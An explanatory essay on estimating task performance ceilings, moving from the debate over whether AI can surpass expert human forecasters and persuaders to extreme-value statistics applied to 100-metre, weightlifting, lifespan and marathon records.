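# Estimating task performance ceilings from the statistics of human records

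## What a performance ceiling is and why it is in dispute

A performance ceiling is the best score that any performer, human or machine, could reach on a task under stated rules, with stated resources and information. Headroom is the distance between the best human score and that ceiling. Both are easy to find on some tasks. For example, nobody can score above 100 percent on a spelling test, and good spellers reach that score, so the headroom is zero. Both are harder to find on noisy tasks, where chance affects the score. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning may have used all the available evidence or missed half of it, and we can't tell which from the election result.

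People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) care about headroom because it limits how far a machine could outperform the best people. If the best human forecasters and persuaders already work close to the ceiling, even an enormously capable AI system could do only slightly better. If they work far below it, an AI system could forecast or persuade much better than anyone has so far.

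### The claim that people are already near the limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, includes a short passage predicting how far AI can surpass human performance. They expect there to be few real-world mental tasks on which human limitations allow AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. On many other tasks, they think the "irreducible error", meaning error caused by inherent randomness, is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

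They name two such tasks. They predict that AI will not do "meaningfully" better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The words about self-interest narrow the persuasion claim considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a set of tests in which language models tried to persuade volunteers. Some volunteers only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others stood to lose a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests do not necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. So an AI system could shift opinions more than any human canvasser without contradicting their prediction. They also acknowledge that they are unsure how much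 to allow for well-known minor human weaknesses, such as poorly judged probabilities in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion, so it is unclear whether a machine that wins only because it never gets tired would count against their prediction.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published in September 2025, explains why forecasting belongs in a different class from chess. Chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, which gives a fast machine a decisive advantage. The guide argues that the computation in forecasting is fairly simple by comparison. Better data and training can improve forecasts greatly, but once a team of experts has both, it needs only modest software to extract nearly all the information in the evidence.

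They argue that AI systems will be far easier to control if they never become much more capable than people who work with AI assistance, and easier still if the fear of superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

### The claim that the human best is an accident

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level".

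Part of the group's case comes from records. The most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools improve even the best person's performance. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have picked professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. The group compares declaring the current leader unbeatable to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles per hour and taking this for the speed of light.

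This shows that the best performer so far is a poor guide to the best possible performer. It does not show how much room is left, since a long series of broken records could also occur just below a ceiling. The group also argues that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate probabilities about distant events, so it would be odd if evolution had brought them exactly to the maximum. This argument has some force, but it is limited because almost any competent reasoner ends up near the ceiling on a sufficiently noisy task, whatever evolution did. For example, everyone who bets on a fair coin already predicts it as well as possible. AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that people know so little about the limits of forecasting that those limits might lie anywhere, even at the present human level.

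Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) starts from the best argument for a low ceiling. Small errors in what a forecaster knows grow over time, as they do in weather models, and many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements for each step further into the future. Extra intelligence might therefore improve predictions very little. Sotala accepts these limits but argues that their existence doesn't show that humans are close to reaching them. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people simulating a situation in their heads handle about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory holds no more. By contrast, computer models handle thousands of variables. The additional variables help predict elections or wars only if they carry information about the outcome, and the size of human working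 memory doesn't show whether they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor felt that the reply from AI Futures Project had misunderstood their position. They had never tied human ability to biology. A savanna-dweller brought to the present could not predict an election, whereas modern forecasters can because they have polls, training and software. They also do not regard irreducible error as "a specific number that is fixed for all time", since better polling lowers it. This makes their position more reasonable but harder to test. If AI keeps improving the tools that human teams use, human performance will rise along with AI performance, so a fair contest has to specify in advance which tools and data each side may use.

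Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a study of how much prediction markets add to simple polls and statistical models, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but with their opponents about nearly everything else. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and he doubts that AI will do much better than a crude rule of thumb in the next few years. He therefore expects AI to become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting, but wildly superhuman at most other tasks. To him, using forecasting as the test case is like taking comfort from AI's failure to beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If he is right, a low ceiling in forecasting doesn't support a general rule about human and machine ability.

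The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that Reeves could be right, but that he leaned about 70 to 30 towards there being room for improvement. Contests between people and machines have not settled the question. AI has probably drawn level with the typical superforecaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), but the typical superforecaster's performance is a reference point, not a ceiling.

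### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Some of this disagreement arises because people use the word "limit" for different things. It can mean the human endpoint, which is the best result that people like those observed so far could reach under present conditions. It can also mean the performance ceiling, which is the best result that any possible performer could reach with the given information and resources. Or it can mean a perfect score, the top of the scale, which may be out of reach for everyone.

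The best human score on a task can be far below the best possible score, as an invented game shows. A screen shows a hundred random digits for two seconds, and players then guess the colour of a lamp. The lamp turns red if the digits add up to more than 450 and green otherwise. In one round in ten, at random, a hidden switch swaps the colours. Ten thousand people play for a month. Nobody can add a hundred digits in two seconds, so they guess from a rough impression of how many eights and nines are on the screen. The three best players finish with 69.6, 69.8 and 70 percent correct, while a player who could add the digits in time would average 90 percent.

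A statistician might estimate the human endpoint at 71 percent from how tightly the top scores bunch together, and could well be right. But a cheap camera connected to a calculator scores 90 percent. Nothing that sees only the digits can beat that in the long run, because the switch is unrelated to the digits. The performance ceiling is therefore 90 percent, the headroom is 20 points, and a perfect score is unreachable. The human scores bunch at 70 because everybody has similar eyes and the same two seconds, so the bunching provides no information about what a camera could do.

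The limits can also change independently. If the players get ten minutes and a pencil, they reach 90 percent too. This raises the human endpoint by 19 points but doesn't change the ceiling for anyone who sees only the digits. If a player can see the hidden switch, that player's ceiling rises to 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect believe that good forecasting teams, like the players with extra time and a pencil, have already reached the ceiling for the information they have, while AI Futures Project suspects that they are still below it.

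"The best human score" is also ambiguous. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists several standards a machine might beat, including the average person, the average of many people's answers, the best single person, and an imaginary team in which whoever knows most about each question answers it. The average of many people's answers is harder to beat than the average person because individual errors partly cancel, but it can be better or worse than the best individual. The forecasting prediction is specifically about teams, so a machine that beats only the best individual has not refuted it.

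Cunningham also points to tasks on which human judgment defines success. A sentence means what people take it to mean, and companies that moderate online content often count a decision as correct if most of their paid raters agree with it. On these tasks, human consensus is the ceiling by definition. A machine can outdo individual raters by being more consistent, but it cannot be right when all of them disagree with it. Low headroom on such a task results from how people score it and is not a finding about human ability.

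### Information, unavoidable error and calibration

In the lamp game, the camera gets 10 percent of rounds wrong. This is its irreducible error, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor with a given information set. An information set is everything a predictor is allowed to know when it predicts. Irreducible error depends on the information set, and in this game it is zero for someone who can see the switch.

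The same disagreement arises over forecasts of asteroid strikes and wars. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor class this as uncertainty about a fact that already exists. By contrast, they attribute the uncertainty in an analyst's 10 percent risk of nuclear war within a decade largely to the unknowable way the future unfolds. AI Futures Project quotes and criticizes this passage, arguing that a god with complete foreknowledge would say either 0 or 100 percent in both cases.

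The critics have the stronger argument about estimating ceilings, though it helps them less than they might hope. The uncertainty about YR4 was irreducible for a person who had only the first telescope data, but it disappeared for those who could wait for more. Similarly, a forecaster who could read every general's private messages would surely predict wars better than one who reads newspapers. But real forecasters, human or artificial, mostly have the newspapers. A perfect score is what a forecaster who knew everything could achieve, while the argument about AI is over the ceiling for a forecaster with ordinary sources.

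Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the lamp game, the lamp turns red in nine of ten rounds where the digits add up to more than 450. A player who says "90 percent red" in those rounds is calibrated. A player who says "certainly red" is right equally often but is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure in forecasting, is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. If both players treat green rounds in the same way, the calibrated player scores 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.10. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Someone who says "50 percent" in every round is also calibrated, since the lamp turns red about half the time, but scores 0.25.

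The gap between 0.09 and 0.10 is the kind of room for improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor left open. A machine could close this gap without knowing more about the digits than the overconfident player did.

### Three ways to estimate a limit

Neither side in the dispute over AI measured the ceiling it was arguing about. Three methods for estimating limits from existing data have long been used outside that dispute.

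Extreme-value statistics examines how the best recorded results thin out towards the top, and uses this to estimate whether they are approaching an endpoint and where it lies. This is the human endpoint, because every result in the data came from a person competing under the conditions of the time. Applied to the lamp game, the method would give an estimate of about 71 percent, with no indication that the camera was possible.

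A second approach estimates unavoidable error directly, from how often identical or nearly identical cases turn out differently. Someone who showed the same hundred digits many times would see the lamp change colour in a tenth of the rounds, and could work out the 90 percent ceiling without testing any players. This method measures the ceiling only for the information that the researcher used to decide which cases count as identical.

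Researchers can also estimate the performance ceiling by extrapolating a learning curve, which plots performance against practice, data, computing power or time. If the curve bends towards a level it seems unlikely to cross, they take that level as their estimate. This method finds the ceiling only if the kind of learner on the curve can reach it. A curve of players practising with two seconds per screen would flatten out near the human endpoint, 19 points below the ceiling.

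## The 100-metre sprint and the statistics of extreme values

Insurers use extreme-value statistics to estimate how severe a flood or storm could be, based on records of milder ones. Since 2006, a group of statisticians in the Netherlands has used the same method to estimate how fast a person could run 100 metres. The sprint suits the method well because officials time it to a hundredth of a second, thousands of athletes compete in it, and the task hardly changes from one race to the next. The Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt set the current men's record of 9.58 seconds in 2009.

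Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, use the fast times of thousands of athletes, most of whom never held a record, to estimate the fastest time that somebody could run "tomorrow". They reject the simpler method of plotting the world record over the years and extending the line, because there are too few records and because such a line concerns the distant future.

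### From the top results to an endpoint

The statistician first converts times into speeds, so that the best results are the highest numbers. A time of 10.00 seconds corresponds to an average speed of 36 km/h, and Bolt's record to about 37.6 km/h. The statistician then chooses a high threshold, such as 36 km/h, discards every result below it, and looks at how far the remaining speeds exceed it.

A theorem describes the pattern of these excesses. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards the bell-shaped normal distribution, almost regardless of what the measurements are. Similarly, the excesses over a threshold tend towards a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, under mild conditions. The statistician therefore doesn't need to know how speed varies among ordinary runners. Near the top, a curve with two adjustable numbers is enough. The scale, σ, measures how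 widely the excesses spread, and the extreme value index, γ, determines the shape of the tail. Of all results above the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than an amount t is

(1 + γt/σ)^(−1/γ).

This formula is used because it has a property that Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, call threshold stability. If the tail settles into a fixed shape as the threshold rises, and after that only stretches or shrinks, then raising the threshold further must leave the shape unchanged. Generalized Pareto curves are the only curves that behave like this. When the threshold rises by v, γ stays the same and the scale changes from σ to σ + γv.

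The sign of γ therefore determines whether the curve has an end. If γ is positive, the scale grows as the threshold rises, and the tail has no end. Large fortunes follow this pattern, since billionaires exceed a billion by much more than millionaires exceed a million. If γ is zero, the scale stays constant and the tail is exponential, so each further step up eliminates the same fraction of the remaining results. An exponential tail has no end either, but *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) notes that some distributions with a finite limit also have a γ of zero.

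If γ is negative, the scale shrinks by |γ| for every unit the threshold rises. It reaches zero at the original threshold plus σ/|γ|, and no results lie beyond this endpoint.

In an invented example for sprinters, the threshold is 36.0 km/h, the scale is 0.3 and γ is −0.20. Results above the threshold then exceed it by 0.25 km/h on average. Raising the threshold to 36.5 km/h reduces the scale to 0.2 and the average excess to 0.17, and raising it to 37.0 km/h reduces them to 0.1 and 0.08. Both reach zero at 37.5 km/h, so the fastest possible time in this example is 9.60 seconds.

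A slight change in γ changes the answer a lot. In the table below, only γ varies, while the threshold and scale stay fixed. The last two columns show how many of 1,000 results above 36.0 km/h would exceed two higher speeds.

| γ | Fastest possible speed | Fastest possible time | Results above 36.5 km/h | Results above 37.0 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 37.5 km/h | 9.60 s | 132 | 4 |
| −0.15 | 38.0 km/h | 9.47 s | 147 | 10 |
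| −0.10 | 39.0 km/h | 9.23 s | 162 | 17 |

The limits in the first and last rows differ by 0.37 seconds, a large gap in sprinting, yet the results expected under each would look much alike. A count of 132 typically varies by about 11 in either direction through chance alone, so the number of results above 36.5 km/h barely distinguishes one row from the next. The counts above 37.0 km/h differ more clearly but depend on a handful of performances. With a γ of −0.05 the limit would be 42 km/h, or 8.57 seconds, and as γ approaches zero the limit grows without bound.

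### Estimating γ from real results

The sprint studies estimate γ with the moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan introduced in 1989. The statistician ranks all the speeds, takes the top k, and uses the next speed down as the threshold. For each of the top k speeds, the statistician divides by the threshold and takes the logarithm. M₁ is the average of these logarithms and M₂ is the average of their squares. The estimate is then

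γ = M₁ + 1 − ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂).

M₁ is tiny for sprinters because even the best are only a few percent faster than the threshold, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the ratio of M₂ to the square of M₁. This ratio is 2 in an exponential tail. It is lower in a tail with an end, which lacks the extreme results that would raise the average of the squares. The ratio is about 1.83 when γ is −0.10 and about 1.71 when γ is −0.20. In the invented example, choosing between a limit of 9.23 seconds and one of 9.60 seconds depends on distinguishing these two ratios.

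How well this works depends on k, the number of top results used. Too large a k lowers the threshold and biases the estimate by including results to which the theorem does not yet apply, while too small a k leaves the estimate mostly noise. Freakonometrics' *How Fast the Fastest Human Would Run 100m?*, a worked replication of one of the sprint studies, gives the formula for this noise. When γ is near −0.20, the typical error is about 1/√k. With 100 top results, γ could easily be off by 0.10, which is the whole range of values in the table. With 1,000 results, the typical error falls to about 0.03.

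There is no agreed rule for choosing k. One option is to estimate the bias and noise for each k and choose the k that minimizes their combined effect. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues instead pick the k at which several different estimators agree most closely. Einmahl and He calculate the limit for every k between 3 and 7 percent of their sample and report the median. Rounding also affects the estimates, because many athletes share the same time to the hundredth of a second. Freakonometrics found that these ties made the estimates jump erratically from one k to the next until the tied times were spread evenly across the hundredth.

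Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues show how unreliable estimates from a few hundred results can be, using men's best marks in six indoor events. For the 1,500 metres, they first fitted a complete extreme-value distribution to 296 personal bests and got a γ of −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.04. This implied a limit of about 3 minutes 11 seconds, some 20 seconds faster than the best time in the data. The fitted distribution failed a standard test of fit, as did those for the other five events. With a method that makes assumptions only about the tail, they got a γ of −0.38 for the same athletes, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.24, which does not overlap the first.

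They also tested endpoint estimates on simulated data, where they knew the true limit, and called the estimates' behaviour "quite erratic". The usual formulas can put the limit below a result already achieved, so the researchers replace any such estimate with the best existing result.

### Four estimates of the fastest possible time

The econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus made the first estimate for the 100 metres in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006). They ranked 970 men by personal best, the slowest being 10.30 seconds. The world record was then 9.77. According to Tilburg University, they estimated the limit at 9.29 seconds, and the same method suggested that the men's marathon record could fall by only 49 seconds. Using data from 578 women, they estimated a limit of 10.11 seconds, compared with the record of 10.49 that the American sprinter Florence Griffith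 Joyner had set in 1988.

Einmahl and Sander Smeets revised these figures in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011). They used only personal bests from January 1991 to June 2008 and chose k by minimizing the estimated error. The revised limits were 9.51 seconds for men and 10.33 for women. In August 2009 Bolt ran 9.58, closing most of the gap between the previous record and the estimated men's limit.

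Three years later they repeated the calculation for men, with 1,034 personal bests up to July 2012. Univers' *UvT-econometricians* (2012), an article in Tilburg's university magazine, gives the new limit as 9.36 seconds. The estimated gap between Bolt's record and the limit had grown from 0.07 to 0.22 seconds, although neither the record nor the method had changed.

Einmahl and He's 2025 estimate uses far more data. They collected up to five annual bests per athlete from 1991 to 2023, which gave them 25,244 times from 5,618 men and 11,654 times from 2,528 women. They estimated γ at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, which gives limits of 9.56 seconds for men, 0.02 seconds faster than Bolt's record, and 10.34 seconds for women.

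They regard these numbers as midpoints and say that somebody could well beat them. Their more cautious figures are 95 percent bounds of 9.49 seconds for men and 10.20 for women. If the assumptions hold, a bound calculated this way will be at least as fast as the true limit 95 percent of the time. The University of Amsterdam's *The ultimate 100 meter records* (2025) restates the men's bound as a prediction that a man is highly unlikely to run faster than 9.49 seconds "anytime soon".

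The choice of k still matters, especially for women. Using the top 5 percent of results, instead of the median estimate over many values of k, lowers the men's bound from 9.49 to 9.47 seconds and the women's from 10.20 to 10.11. Einmahl and He attribute the wider margin for women partly to the smaller sample.

The four estimates for men (9.29, 9.51, 9.36 and 9.56) span 0.27 seconds, more than the 0.19 seconds by which the record fell, from 9.77 to 9.58, while statisticians were making them. Nobody has beaten any of these limits, but that is weak evidence in their favour, since a race can only disprove a limit that is too slow. If the true limit were 9.50 seconds, no race could show that an estimate of 9.29 was wrong.

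The women's estimate has passed a slightly better test. Einmahl and He's data start in 1991 and contain no time faster than 10.54 seconds, so they don't include Griffith Joyner's 1988 record of 10.49. The estimated limit is still faster than her record. Her race would have refuted a slower limit, at least if conditions in 1988 were comparable.

### What changes when athletes differ

The earlier studies used one time per athlete and treated the times as random draws from a single distribution. Adding more times per athlete breaks this assumption, because a few very fast people produce most of the very fast times. Einmahl and He measured this effect by taking the 1,000 fastest men's times and looking at the other times by the same athletes. On average, 63 percent of those were also among the fastest 1,000, compared with about 4 percent expected if all the athletes had been equally good.

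Their model therefore gives each athlete a separate distribution with its own fastest possible time. The ultimate record is the fastest of these times.

Differences between athletes make the estimate more precise. If five of the ten runners in a race always break 10 seconds and the other five never do, the number who break 10 seconds is always five, whereas it would vary from race to race if each runner had a 50 percent chance. Similarly, a stable group of very fast athletes makes the top of the rankings less subject to luck than the older formulas assumed. Taking this into account lowers the variance of the estimate by about 35 percent, which makes the margin of error about a fifth narrower. It does not change the central estimate, which comes from the same formula as before, so the change from 9.36 to 9.56 seconds is due to the additional data and the choice of k.

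This precision also depends on assuming that an athlete's annual bests are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. But sprinters improve, get injured and grow old. If an athlete's five times all come from the same few good years, they contain less information than five independent times would, and the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one.

The limit here is the fastest personal limit among athletes who already compete. Under Einmahl and He's assumptions, this is practically equal to the limit of a larger, idealized population, but no set of times can directly show how fast a child who has not yet raced will be able to run.

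### Stable conditions and what a record measures

All these estimates apply only to present conditions. Einmahl and Magnus describe their limit as what is possible "given today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws". Einmahl and He likewise ask for the ultimate record "under the current conditions". A new kind of shoe or a change in training could produce a time faster than 9.49 seconds even if the statistics were correct.

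The method also requires stable conditions throughout the period the sample covers. Drugs are the most obvious problem. Einmahl and Smeets left out times from before 1991 because doping controls had been inadequate. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, faced the same problem in Olympic weightlifting. Laboratories re-tested stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympic Games and found 61 doping violations in the sport, 34 of them by medallists. At a bodyweight of 86 kilograms, the heaviest women's lifts on record date from 2009 and 2012, and nobody has come close to them since. Including those years would have meant treating such lifts as evidence of what is possible today, so Leonelli used only results from 2017 onward.

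Weightlifting results can also differ from a lifter's true ability. Lifters choose the weight for each of their three attempts, and only the heaviest successful one counts. Someone who lifts 185 kilograms and then fails at 190 might have managed 188. Leonelli therefore modelled each lifter's hidden maximum on the day, using 117,892 successful and failed attempts by 5,040 athletes. At a bodyweight of 110 kilograms, the estimated limits for men were 1 to 3 percent above the heaviest recent lifts. When Leonelli fitted the same distribution to the best lifts alone, the limits were 6 and 12 kilograms higher for the two types of lift. Competition results don't show how far below their true maximum lifters set their weights, so Leonelli had to fix part of the model using separate measurements of how consistent maximal strength is.

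Sprinters don't choose a target time in this way, but a championship winner who slows down before the line also records a slower time than they could have run.

Einmahl and He assume that γ is negative, and so that a limit exists. This is reasonable for sprinting, because human speed surely has some limit and their estimate of −0.20 is many standard errors below zero. Leonelli instead calculates the probability that a limit exists, which is above 99.9 percent for men and 96 and 94 percent for the two women's lifts. Even a small chance that γ is close to zero allows for enormous limits, which makes an average over the possible limits meaningless. Leonelli therefore reports the median limit and the chance that the limit lies within a certain percentage of what people have already lifted.

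### The dispute over the longest possible life

For human lifespan, γ is so close to zero that analysts using similar methods disagree on whether there is a limit. The oldest person on reliable record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122.

In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Nature* that the maximum human lifespan is fixed. Part of their evidence was that the highest age at death reported each year had risen until the mid-1990s and then declined. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, traced the decline to how Dong and colleagues had combined records from England and Wales, France, Japan and the United States. The records covered different years, so the number of deaths after age 110 ranged from 0 to 42 a year. The oldest of 42 people is likely to be older than the oldest of five, so the yearly maximum rose and fell with the number of deaths. Newman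 and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, found further errors in the same analysis, including rounding that affected some ages more than others. They reported that the limit disappeared when they corrected these errors.

Rootzén and Zholud then applied extreme-value theory to the carefully verified ages at death of 566 people who lived past 110. They had to correct for truncation. The database mostly covers deaths between two fixed dates, so it misses people who turned 110 shortly before the closing date and died after it. These people are disproportionately the longest-lived, so leaving them out can make lifespan appear to have a limit. Correcting for truncation removed an apparent limit of 116 years from the Japanese data.

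Rootzén and Zholud estimated γ at −0.03 for the whole sample (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.06). Since zero fits the data well, they adopted an exponential tail. After age 110, people have about a 47 percent chance of surviving each further year, regardless of age. They concluded that human life has no finite limit.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because their interval for γ includes −0.12, −0.03 and zero. If the average remaining life at 110 stays at their estimate of 1.34 years, a γ of −0.12 implies a limit of about 122 years, roughly the age Calment reached, while −0.03 implies about 156 and zero implies no limit.

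In *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory* (2019), Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan came to the opposite conclusion, that a finite limit exists. John Einmahl, one of the three, had also worked on the sprint studies. They studied about 285,000 Dutch residents who had died between 1986 and 2015 at the age of 92 or older. Tilburg University (2017) announced estimated limits of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men, with no increase over 30 years. Calment had lived almost seven years longer than the women's limit, so it cannot apply to people in general, even if it holds for the Dutch.

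The large sample was less helpful than it seems. According to *Human mortality at extreme age*, 97 percent of these people died at 101 or younger, nobody had verified the ages, and the analysis ignored truncation. The low ages matter because the risk of death rises steeply until at least 105. In a generalized Pareto distribution, a rising risk always implies an upper limit on lifespan, but this is not true of every distribution. Under the Gompertz model, which demographers often use for mortality from middle age onwards, the risk rises forever and lifespan has no upper limit. If lifespans follow such a pattern, a generalized Pareto curve fitted mainly to people in their nineties will produce a limit that does not exist.

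Belzile and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed the Dutch data. As they raised the threshold from 98 years, γ rose steadily, and it appeared to be positive at 107. It would have stayed about the same if the generalized Pareto distribution had fitted well from the start. When Einmahl and He made a similar check on the sprint data by varying k, γ stayed fairly stable, which is a good reason to trust the sprint estimate more than the Dutch lifespan estimate.

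Belzile and colleagues then combined data from several countries and calculated the limit on lifespan for three age thresholds. Using everyone who had lived to 105, they estimated it at about 135 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 131 to 143. With a threshold of 108, the estimate rose to 147 and the interval ran from 133 to beyond 180. With a threshold of 110, the limit was above 180 if it existed at all, and the interval had no upper end. They suspect that the theory applies only from about 109, where data are scarce because each extra year on the threshold cuts the sample roughly in half. The data are evidence against any general limit near 115 or 120, but they can't distinguish a limit of 150 from no limit.

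In *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) defended their original analysis but added that the question hardly matters in practice. Even if Rootzén and Zholud were right, people would be very unlikely to live much beyond 120, and they regard this improbability as an effective limit. The two sides are close on this point, since Rootzén and Zholud expected the oldest age reached in the following 25 years to fall between 119 and 128. Belzile and colleagues compare surviving from 110 to 130 to tossing 20 heads in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million.

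The two kinds of limit still lead to different predictions. If γ is zero, the record depends on how many people try to break it. Under Rootzén and Zholud's estimates, each doubling of the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected lifespan record by about 11 months, indefinitely and even if medicine doesn't improve. Under a true limit, the gains would shrink with each doubling until they almost stopped.

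## The marathon and predicted limits that were broken

No sprinter has yet beaten any of the estimated limits for the 100 metres, but marathon results have been a much harder test of such estimates. On 26 April 2026 the Kenyan runner Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, which was 65 seconds faster than the previous men's record and the first official marathon under two hours. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia (1:59:41) and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda (2:00:28) also beat the old record in the same race. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, confirmed Sawe's time as a world record on 23 July (*Ratified*, 2026).

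### Published limits and the runs that beat them

According to Outside magazine, the British marathon runner Ron Hill dismissed talk of a two-hour marathon in 1981 and suggested 2:05 as a more realistic limit. Paul Tergat of Kenya beat that time in 2003, running 2:04:55.

Einmahl and Magnus, who made the first extreme-value estimate for the sprint, also estimated limits for the marathon in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*. They put the men's limit at 2:04:06, but Haile Gebrselassie of Ethiopia ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, two years after they first published the estimate. They put the women's limit at 2:06:35, almost nine minutes faster than the record of 2:15:25 that Paula Radcliffe of Britain had set in 2003.

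*Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017), a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, repeated Einmahl and Magnus's study with newer data, including the personal bests of 2,223 male and 1,532 female marathon runners. The estimated limit for men was 1:59:55, three minutes faster than the record at the time, and the limit for women was 2:15:17, only eight seconds faster than Radcliffe's record. In about a decade, estimates from closely related methods had become four minutes faster for men and almost nine minutes slower for women. Most of this change comes from the extreme value index, γ. The more negative γ is, the closer the limit lies to the best existing results. Einmahl and Magnus had estimated γ at −0.27 for men and −0.11 for women, while Gruisen got −0.17 and −0.27.

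Gruisen also calculated how hard each world record would be to beat and ranked Radcliffe's the hardest of the 26 events. Brigid Kosgei of Kenya beat it by 81 seconds in 2019. Sawe has since beaten the predicted men's limit by 25 seconds. Both runs still fall within Gruisen's 95 percent confidence intervals, which have lower ends of 1:57:00 for men and 2:12:57 for women. But the upper end of the women's interval is 2:17:38, more than two minutes slower than Radcliffe had already run.

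Other researchers ignore the mass of good results and fit a curve to the records alone. A typical choice is an exponential curve,

record in year t = L + A·e^(−kt),

where A is the total improvement still to come at the start, k is how quickly the improvement slows down, and L is the limit. Such a curve has to flatten somewhere, so it always produces a limit, and small changes in the data can move that limit a long way.

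In *Are there limits to running world records?*, Nevill and Whyte (2005) fitted S-shaped curves to record speeds in middle- and long-distance running and concluded that the men's records were within 1 to 3 percent of their limits. A marathon run 3 percent faster than Tergat's 2:04:55 would take about 2:01:17. Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya ran 2:01:09 in 2022, and Sawe was 4.5 percent faster than Tergat. Nevill and Whyte also suggested that the women's 1,500-metre record of 3:50.46 might already have reached its limit, but Genzebe Dibaba of Ethiopia ran 3:50.07 in 2015.

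*The Citius End* (Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues, 2008) fitted exponential curves to 3,263 world records in 147 Olympic events. It split each event's history into periods and estimated the limit from the last one. It calculated that the records of 2007 had reached 99 percent of their limits on average, and predicted that half would come within 0.05 percent by 2027. For a marathon, 0.05 percent is about four seconds. The men's marathon record has fallen by almost five minutes since 2007, or 4 percent. One event can't refute a claim about half of all records, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to any particular event.

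The biologist Mark Denny compared three statistical models in *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008). According to the journal's summary, *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s*, he expected men to improve on Gebrselassie's marathon record by between 2 minutes 7 seconds and 4 minutes 23 seconds. Even subtracting the larger improvement from Gebrselassie's fastest time, 2:03:59, gives 1:59:36, six seconds slower than Sawe's run. Denny thought women could eventually reach 2:12:41, and that female marathon runners might be the first to test his predictions. Tigst Assefa of Ethiopia beat that time in 2023, running 2:11:53.

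In *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (2019), Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University, analyzed the same kind of curve more carefully. He calculated the range in which new records should fall and attached odds to each time. At odds of 1 in 10, the limits were 1:58:05 for men and 2:05:31 for women.

The table also includes Joyner's (1991) physiological estimate, from *Modeling*, and Arderiu and de Fondeville's (2022) study of new running shoes, *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon*. The men's times for Nevill and Whyte and for Berthelot and colleagues come from applying their general percentages to the marathon record of the time.

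| Estimate | Method | Men's limit | First man to beat it | Women's limit | First woman to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, 1981 | A runner's judgement | 2:05:00 | Tergat, 2003 | – | – |
| Joyner, 1991 | Physiology | 1:57:58 | Nobody | – | – |
| Nevill and Whyte, 2005 | S-shaped curve | About 2:01:17 at the fastest | Kipchoge, 2022 | – | – |
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | Extreme values | 2:04:06 | Gebrselassie, 2008 | 2:06:35 | Nobody |
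| Berthelot and colleagues, 2008 | Exponential curves | About 2:03:11 | Kimetto, 2014 | – | – |
| Denny, 2008 | Three statistical models | At most 4:23 below Gebrselassie's record | Sawe, 2026 | 2:12:41 | Assefa, 2023 |
| Gruisen, 2017 | Extreme values | 1:59:55 | Sawe, 2026 | 2:15:17 | Kosgei, 2019 |
| Angus, 2019 | Exponential curve, 1-in-10 odds | 1:58:05 | Nobody | 2:05:31 | Nobody |
| Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2022 | Extreme values with a trend | 1:58:13 (for 2025) | Nobody | 2:12:55 (for 2025) | Assefa, 2023 |

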